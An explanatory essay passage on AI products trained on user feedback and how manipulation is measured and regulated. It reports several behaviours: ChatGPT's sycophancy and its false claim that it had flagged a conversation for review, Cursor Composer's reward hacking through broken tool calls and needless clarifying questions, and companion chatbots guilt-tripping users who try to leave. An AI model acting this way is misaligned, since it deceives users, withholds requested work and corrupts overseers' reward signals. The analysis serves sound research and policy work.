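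Users noticed the problem within days. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, called GG, and this took about 24 hours. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

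OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its first account, it promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether that would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because HH would have scored well on a measure that counts how many users come back each day.

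The evidence that the thumbs signal contributed comes from the company, which called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the signal. The employees' account agrees with the company's explanation, as they found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

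OpenAI continued to set targets for usage. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. A business target can influence which version managers choose to release, even though it isn't a training reward.

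### Cursor and updates every five hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on reactions faster and more openly than most companies. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

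0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the best policy is to show it only when p is above 25%. The model trained with a more elaborate version of this reward makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accept roughly as many suggestions as before with a fifth fewer interruptions. Here the reward includes a cost for bothering people, and training made the product less intrusive.

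In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automated tests and releases the result. The speed matters because policy gradients work best on data from the version being trained. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

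Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a task has a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt earns −0.4 on average. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Nothing rewarded the broken calls directly, but training presumably made proper attempts at hard tasks less likely, which made other actions, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

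In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, though the post doesn't explain how.

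Tab and Composer could both avoid a penalty by doing nothing. The designers wanted this in Tab, because users don't miss suggestions they never see. In Composer, however, doing nothing leaves users without the work they asked for.

### What real users catch

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users want to get something done and are less forgiving, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

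A programmer soon notices when an assistant produces broken commands or keeps asking questions instead of writing code, and can check the code independently by running it. But a user's annoyance helps only if it lowers the reward or somebody looks into it. Cursor threw out the examples with broken commands, so users' reactions to them never reached the training. It found the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

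The argument is weaker for mistakes that take time to appear. Most Composer users respond within an hour of an edit. If the code contains a security hole that nobody finds for months, the edit stays in place and counts as a success.

Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". This argument is weakest for flattery, where that condition can fail without anyone complaining. The people who tried HH in the A/B test liked it and came back more often, so their reactions supported the release. After the release, users exposed the problem faster than OpenAI's evaluations had, by complaining in public about flattery that was absurd enough to mock. GG, which was milder, stayed in use.

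In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. In May 2025, after the rollback, the chatbot encouraged Brooks's belief that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. He took nearly a month to realise what was happening. When he asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to give similar false confirmations, but there is no evidence that training on feedback caused ChatGPT's false confirmation.

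Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which advised him, among other things, to give problematic replies a thumbs-down. That would have worked only for replies he knew were bad. During the weeks when he believed the chatbot, he had no reason to give a thumbs-down, and any approval he gave would have counted in favour of the replies that misled him.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps are a harder case, because the company may see keeping someone in conversation as success. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

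Five of the apps used manipulation in 37.4% of replies on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, used none. In the manipulative replies, the chatbots suggested that people were leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, claimed to need them, demanded an answer, ignored the farewell or described restraining them.

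To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They assigned each person at random to one of six replies and measured how long the person stayed. In a separate experiment, they showed other people the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
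|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. A hint that the chatbot had more to say made them curious, and its other replies mostly made them angry or drew a polite answer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward based on whether the user keeps chatting would count those messages as successes.

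Rewarding retention might discourage the cruder tactics, since people who saw them were more inclined to quit. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, explains that people often recognise guilt and coercion and become wary. But people who saw the most effective tactic, a hint that there was one more thing, were not measurably more likely to say they would quit than those who saw a neutral reply. Participants were judging a single message in an imagined app, and they might feel differently after a month of such hints.

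De Freitas and colleagues attribute the apps' behaviour to design. They point out that most of the apps earn more when people stay longer, and that Flourish, which has a different purpose, behaved differently. This evidence is consistent with deliberate design, but a company with the same motive could get the same result by training on engagement, without anyone asking for clingy goodbyes. The behaviour could also come from the characters, many of which are created by users on some of these apps, or from the text the models learned from. Chai's 2023 chatbot, for example, had learned from novels, which include characters begging each other to stay.

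Of the five apps, only Chai has a published account of selecting replies for engagement, and it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells. This is weak evidence against engagement training as the cause, because the studies are two years apart and Chai may have changed its methods. The audit recorded only the apps' messages, so it can't show whether training or design produced the behaviour. An investigator would need to compare the same chatbot, with the same characters and instructions, before and after training on users' reactions.

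## What is known about feeds, notifications and advertising in use

Feeds, notifications and advertisements reach far more people than companion apps, and researchers have tested them in large experiments. Nearly all of these experiments involve supervised ranking or settings that people chose, so they are evidence about optimising for engagement in general and only indirectly about RL.

### What engagement ranking picks

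*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with an unranked one for the same people. At the time, Twitter used supervised ranking, which predicted ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

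These are the average differences between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD):

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, and the reader would prefer it about 45% of the time. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards people's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its tweets made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

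The gap between engagement and stated wishes was therefore a gap about politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the algorithm had picked.

Ranking by stated wishes also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them, the top ten were less angry and less hostile, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before.

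The audit looked at each feed once, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anybody's views. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to increase later engagement by provoking people. A model that predicts replies will rank angry tweets higher if people reply to them, even if the model has no effect on the readers.

### Re-ranking live feeds

Outsiders can now change a feed without the platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts before they appear on screen. Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X for ten days to move posts likely to polarise people lower in the feed. The gap between how warmly participants rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the effect's size, because the experiment ran during the most heated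 phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term changes.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives in their desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources. The alternatives used language models and other classifiers to score posts by fixed criteria. None learned from users' reactions, so the study did not test RL or a bandit.

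Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in ratings shrank by about 1.5 points, roughly the average increase in the United States over two and a half years. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one small effect at the 5% significance level is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the result on X. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

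Time spent barely changed, falling by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rising by 19 on X. This suggests that a platform can show less divisive content without losing much engagement, although participants' phone apps were unaffected. The result fits with the audit of Twitter if angry posts draw replies away from less angry ones without making people stay much longer overall. In that case, rewarding a system for replies would push it towards showing angry posts much more strongly than rewarding it for total time would.

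### Experiments that found little or no effect

In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed for three months, in an experiment that Guess and colleagues published in 2023. It compared the companies' full ranking systems, which mainly use supervised learning, with hardly any ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that the change cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively, probably because the normal feeds also filter for quality. Stray and colleagues report that neither this experiment nor related ones, which removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources, affected polarisation.

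*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on whether video recommendations lead people to extreme views. Nearly 9,000 participants watched videos on a site that imitated YouTube, then answered questions about their views. They watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. The researchers controlled how partisan the recommendations were, so no algorithm was learning from the participants.

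These results count against the strongest claims about feeds but leave several other possibilities open. If engagement ranking quickly made most people more extreme, three months without it should have made a visible difference.

An experiment can miss an effect that builds up slowly. With 9,000 people in two equal groups, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations (SD). If one session shifted people's views by 0.01 SD, the experiment would almost certainly miss it. An 80% chance of detecting that shift would require about 157,000 people in each group. Fifty such sessions would shift views by 0.5 SD if the effects added up, though they might equally well fade between sessions.

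An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of participants moved by 0.5 SD and nobody else moved, the average would again be 0.01 SD.

An experiment that removes ranking may also miss effects that ranking has already had. In the example of calm and anxious users, ten evenings of streak warnings leave nearly everyone permanently anxious. If researchers then switched half of the users to praise, the anxious ones would keep opening messages just as often. The researchers would find almost no effect of warnings, even though they had caused the anxiety in the first place. Similarly, people who had used Facebook for years before 2020 might have kept whatever opinions the feed had given them.

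As Milli and colleagues point out, changing the feed for a sample of users doesn't change what everybody else posts. If writers have learned that angry posts reach more people, the chronological feed will contain those posts too.

### When looking further ahead helped users

Companies also want to know whether a change that works this week will still work next year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most of them thought short and long experiments rarely show effects in opposite directions. At Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

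The size of an effect can change a lot over time. Experts said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the part of the effect yet to appear halves each month, a two-week test would detect only 29% of the final effect.

The experts also named cases where reversals are more common, including some tactics that people tend to call manipulative. One is aggressive selling in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. Another is low-quality content. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, including filters against clickbait, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube moved "trashy" videos down, watch time was 0.5% lower than the comparison group's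 after three weeks but higher after three months. Both companies were adjusting supervised ranking by hand.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) is the best-known example from advertising. In it, Google researchers studied how people learn to ignore search ads, which they call "ads blindness". Suppose a results page has four ads and people click on each one 2% of the time, for 8 clicks per 100 searches. Adding two less relevant ads lowers the average rate to 1.6% but raises the total to 9.6 clicks, so a short test would favour six ads. If people then become 30% less likely to click, the total falls to 6.7, and four ads would have been better for Google as well as its users.

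Researchers can separate this learning from the immediate effect by giving both groups the same four ads again after a few months. If the people who used to see six ads now click 5.6 times per 100 searches and the others still click 8 times, the difference is learned.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that what people learn depends on the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked, and of the pages those ads lead to. Good ads can make people more willing to look at the next one. The researchers used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. According to a blog post about the work, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google then halved its advertising on mobile devices. People made that decision using experiments and predictions, so it is evidence about longer horizons, not about reinforcement learning.

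Notifications show a similar pattern. Facebook once limited some users' notifications to the relevant ones. Their time on the site fell at first, but Sigerson and colleagues report that after a year it was higher than the comparison group's. *Mobile apps in retail* describes a seven-week experiment with 17,500 participants, in which more frequent notifications led more people to delete the app. Those notifications weren't personalised, so no algorithm was choosing who got them.

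Instagram reduced its notifications by asking a better question. It had used supervised learning to predict who would click on a daily summary of friends' stories, which meant sending many summaries to people who would have looked at the stories anyway. Meta (2022) describes an experiment that dropped each summary with a 50% probability. Its engineers used the results to train a model of the difference

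P(active if Instagram sends the summary) − P(active if it doesn't)

and sent summaries only where this difference was large. Suppose one person is active on 95% of days with a summary and 94% without, while another is active on 30% and 22%. The first may click more often, but the summary does far more to bring back the second. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with this model, and engagement didn't fall.

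This probably annoyed fewer people. However, the model also picks out the people whose behaviour a notification changes most, and their activity alone can't show whether they were glad of the reminder or had been trying to use Instagram less. The method is neither a bandit nor full RL. Of these notification tests, only Twitter's involved RL. In that test, O'Brien and colleagues sent fewer notifications and still gained daily users.

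The evidence shows that a longer horizon does not always lead to more manipulation. A longer horizon helped where people could defend themselves, such as by ignoring ads or deleting an app, and where their doing so eventually hurt the company. None of these cases resembles that of the anxious users, whose harm showed up as more opens. In most of them, staff were also comparing only a few settings, so there was little optimisation pressure.

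### People learn from the product too

Ads blindness is an example of users learning while a company learns about them. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) studied another in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They modelled people as reinforcement learners, with likes as the reward, and fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums.

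The model assumes that people choose how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. A simple version gives a gap of τ days the cost

C/τ + Rτ

where C is how much the person minds the effort and R is the average reward they have learned to expect per day. The cost is lowest at τ = √(C/R). With C at 4, someone who expects a reward of 1 a day would post every two days, and someone who expects 4 would post daily. After each post, the person compares the likes with what they expected and adjusts.

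For about 70% of Instagram users, this kind of learning explained the timing of posts better than a fixed habit did. The gap between posts was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when the person's estimated reward was high. On the forums it was 8% to 18% shorter.

These figures alone don't show that likes caused the posting, because someone on an interesting holiday might post more often and also get more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes and the researchers controlled the likes. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0–9 likes than when it got 10–19. This supports a causal effect, at least over a short session with small stakes.

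People differed a good deal in how they responded to likes, and one of the four groups the researchers identified hardly responded at all. A later study of 2,696 Twitter users, *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, found a mixture of reward learning and habit, with more signs of habit in people who posted more often. A habitual poster may keep posting for some time after the likes stop, so a short experiment that removes likes could underestimate their earlier influence.

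A ranking algorithm affects how many likes a post gets, because it decides how many people see the post. It could therefore raise activity by giving occasional posters a large audience at the right moment. This would work only if users respond to such rewards. The two studies show that they do, but neither looked for evidence that a system had learned the tactic.

### What an outsider would need to know

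Suppose an outsider finds that the exercise app sends the most streak warnings to its most anxious users. The algorithm may have learned that warnings make people anxious and that anxious people open more messages. But a marketer may have written a rule, or a manager may have kept a feature that won an A/B test. Anxious users may also just open warnings more often, so the app sends them more, without the warnings affecting their anxiety.

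Policy logs would help to separate these explanations. They would need to record the context, the available options, the probability of each, the choice, the reward and the software version. If every user had a one-in-three chance of seeing a warning in January, and one type of user had a 90% chance in March with no new rule added in between, training probably caused the change. The logs still wouldn't show how the warnings affected people.

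To show that the learned policy changed users, an outsider needs a randomised holdout, a group of users whom the company picks at random and keeps off the policy. If 50% of ordinary users are anxious after three months and only 30% of the holdout are, the policy caused the difference, because users were assigned to the groups by chance. The holdout should get the same messages in random order. Comparing ordinary users with a group that got no messages would measure the effect of messaging as a whole, including the effect of what the copywriters wrote.

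Large companies already keep holdout groups, which are users from whom they withhold a feature. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) describes Twitter users who never received algorithmic push notifications, and Collis's *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* uses a Facebook holdout group as a nine-year advertising experiment. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for randomised groups. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, Sigerson and colleagues report that several methods without randomisation gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

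The outsider also needs the definition of the reward, to check whether the strategy pays and to run the retraining test described earlier.

However, a company may have several objectives. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* distinguishes the formula that ranks items, the metrics used to decide whether to launch a new feature, a team's six-to-twelve-month goals, and the goals of the whole company. Even if the ranking formula is harmless, manipulative features can still be selected at another level. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so there are many launch decisions in which a company could keep something manipulative.

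Public descriptions rarely include enough detail to show which policy a system favours. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the predictions behind its notifications, including whether the user will click, open the app or switch notifications off, but not their weights or how far ahead the system counts consequences. Suppose a notification has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of making the person switch notifications off. If only those two outcomes count, sending it raises the expected score unless the system weights losing the person's permission more than 20 times as heavily as a click. Without the weights, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the system favours sending it.

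None of the field studies of feeds, notifications or ads above combines all this evidence, and none shows that a deployed RL system found a manipulative strategy. The clearest published cases of a live product learning an unwanted strategy, Meta's early goodbyes and Cursor's broken tool calls, came from the companies themselves, whose engineers knew the reward and could see how the system's behaviour had changed.

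## How manipulation is detected and what the law requires to be shown

A company that trains a product on its users' reactions can check for manipulation much more thoroughly than an outsider, because it has the logs, knows the reward and can run experiments. The law affects whether the company has to check, and what a regulator or court must establish if it didn't.

### Tests a developer can run

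The most direct test is a randomised holdout like the one described above, run for at least a year. New users should enter it on their first day, because any effects the policy has already had on people may persist. The company also has to keep track of people who leave. Suppose the exercise app sends random messages to a holdout of 1,000 users and uses the learned policy for another 1,000. After a year, 300 people in the holdout are anxious, compared with 400 in the learned-policy group, but half of those 400 have deleted the app. If nobody else has left, a survey sent through the app will find anxiety in 30% of the holdout and only 25% of the learned-policy group. The harmful policy will look like an improvement unless the company surveys the people who quit.

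A holdout shows how the learned policy affects users, but not whether the reward caused those effects. To test that, the company needs a second policy trained on something other than engagement, such as whether people are still exercising after 90 days. It can start by running both policies on the same 10,000 logged evenings and comparing their choices, without sending any messages. If the policy trained on opens would send anxious users a warning 85% of the time and the other would do so 20% of the time, the difference in reward probably explains the gap. Only a live test can show whether the extra warnings hurt anyone. The second reward may also have faults, though Thumbtack's check for reversed proxies would catch some of them.

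Results also need splitting by user group, because an average can hide targeting. Suppose a policy harms half of a group that makes up 2% of users. That is 1% of all users, or 10,000 people in a product with a million. In a test with 1,000 users on each side, where 5% would have had the same problem anyway, the expected numbers of people with the problem are:

| | Holdout | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
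| 20 susceptible users | 1 | 11 |
| 980 other users | 49 | 49 |
| All 1,000 users | 50 | 60 |

A gap as large as 50 against 60 would appear by chance about one time in three, while a gap as large as 1 against 11, with 20 people in each group, would appear about one time in 800. If the policy also helped ten of the other users, both totals would be 50 and the average would show no difference.

Choosing which group of users to examine is difficult. A company that tries 100 ways of dividing its users will find about five statistically significant differences by chance, even if the policy harms nobody. It can instead group users by how differently the two policies would treat them, using only data from before the experiment. If the policy trained on opens treats most people like the other policy does but sends a small group far more warnings, that group is the obvious one to examine. If the company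 finds harm there, it can check the result on users it hasn't yet analysed.

Engineers can also look for behaviour that grew during training by giving successive versions of a chatbot the same prompts and counting what changes. This would have exposed the early goodbyes at Meta, since about 28 replies in a sample of 1,000 would have contained "bye", up from 7. Counting works only for behaviour that somebody has thought of, so reviewers should also read pairs of old and new replies without a checklist and describe the differences. The prompts need to include real users' histories and profiles, since the chatbots that targeted susceptible users looked normal on standard benchmarks.

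### How often a chatbot manipulates, and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures a chatbot's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

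Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The chatbot was also instructed to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, while for the other half it was instructed not to deceive or make things up.

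Among people who started on the opposite side, these shares switched:

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants could also act on their views. In the finance task, 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative chatbot and 60% of those who had talked to the other chatbot staked bonus money on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. Donations in the policy task and spending on supplements did not differ significantly between the groups.

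To measure propensity, a language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal. The chatbot told to manipulate changed significantly more minds in health, and in finance it was better at strengthening preferences people already had (49% against 42%). On public policy, the two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly, despite the difference in how often they manipulated.

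People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The results support measuring propensity and efficacy separately. They are weaker evidence of the effect of manipulation itself, because no group had a neutral conversation. The chatbots' advantage over the cards therefore includes the effect of ordinary arguments and of being able to ask questions. The counts of tactics are also uncertain, because the language model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

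Results from one place or subject didn't carry over well to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them became more convinced. A company that tested its chatbot only on American investors would therefore learn little about how it affects Indian patients.

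### Benchmarks, and what users notice

A benchmark is cheaper than an experiment with people. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's brand and trying to keep the user talking. Language models judge the replies. The benchmark's name comes from "dark patterns", which are interfaces that mislead or pressure people, such as a cancel button that is hard to find.

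In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) criticise DarkBench for leaving out users, since it can't show whether people notice these patterns or mind them. They showed 34 people eleven situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as the way chatbots talk. Most resisted when they thought a reply was deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

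The sample is small, and people comparing two replies in a study are probably more alert than people chatting at home. Even so, the findings suggest complaints and thumbs-down ratings will mostly expose crude tactics. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary interfaces in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive ones caused a backlash.

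Some participants blamed the company, some the model and some the user. Shi and colleagues avoid that dispute by defining these patterns as manipulative strategies "whether intentional or emergent", which covers behaviour that a system learned in training.

### What these tests miss in a system that adapts

All of these studies assume that the chatbot doesn't change and that it behaves similarly with everyone. But a chatbot trained on users' reactions may behave badly only with certain people, only after weeks of use, or only after its latest update.

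DarkBench can't detect targeting if its prompts don't contain the details that trigger the behaviour. Experiments on people have a better chance, but they can miss an effect limited to a small group. In the study of Gemini, each percentage in the table comes from roughly 500 people, so the difference between two of them has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If 2% of people were susceptible and a chatbot changed the minds of an additional half of them, the total would move by one point. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, and name companionship and mental health as areas for later work.

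The conversations in that study had at least five exchanges each. The chatbot had no earlier history with the participants, and the model didn't learn from them. Cursor, by contrast, can release a retrained model every five hours, so a careful evaluation that takes a month would describe a version users no longer have. A better test for such a product would freeze the current version, give it profiles and histories sampled from real users, and be repeated after every substantial update, though only the company could run it.

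### The EU AI Act and unintended manipulation

When nobody planned a manipulative strategy, the main legal question is whether anyone must have intended it. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish that:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
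- the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that nobody needs to have aimed to distort behaviour. But the word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose, and a bandit algorithm that counts opens has none in the ordinary sense. The Act's preamble partly resolves this by stating that the company need not have intended significant harm.

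The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to systems that manipulate people without the company intending it. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they can "game" training on human feedback. This closely matches the chatbots that learned to encourage simulated users' addictions to get a thumbs-up. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still read "purposefully" more narrowly.

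Authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For most consumer products, the requirement of significant harm will probably be a bigger obstacle than intent. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An app that makes people slightly uneasy about losing a streak is unlikely to meet the requirement, while a chatbot that talks a recovering alcoholic into drinking easily could. The outcome is hard to predict for products that do a little harm to millions of people.

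The threshold also limits what an experiment can prove. Akbulut and colleagues measured only effects short of significant harm, because harming participants would be unethical. A chatbot could therefore do badly in their tests and still be legal. To show that the last two conditions of Article 5(1)(a) are met, a regulator would need something like the company's own holdout results.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, and it has the same threshold of harm. Training for high ratings may produce a system that singles out people who are lonely or easily flattered, but the article lists neither trait.

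### What the Digital Services Act asks of large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, intent hardly matters. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks of their services every year, including risks to mental well-being, and how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

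The regulator can win by showing that the assessment was careless or that the safeguards don't work. It doesn't have to prove that the algorithm learned a manipulative strategy or that anyone planned one. This approach seems better suited to learned behaviour than a ban, because a company can break the law just by failing to investigate.

TikTok's 2025 risk report is an example of an assessment that contains little detail. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok acknowledges the danger of repeatedly showing people similar videos about sensitive subjects. However, the report gives a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes extended use and people comparing themselves with others. It has limited information on what users see after a first video, such as how often similar ones follow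 or whether they become more extreme.

TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that spread out videos on such subjects. As evidence that its measures work, it counts the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the models deal with videos that break no rule, so Isola is right that removals can't show whether somebody still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by what happens to those who do. A randomised comparison of feeds with and without the models would test directly whether they reduce this repetition.

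Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others, but platforms can comply with a general description that leaves out the exact weights. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. A Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

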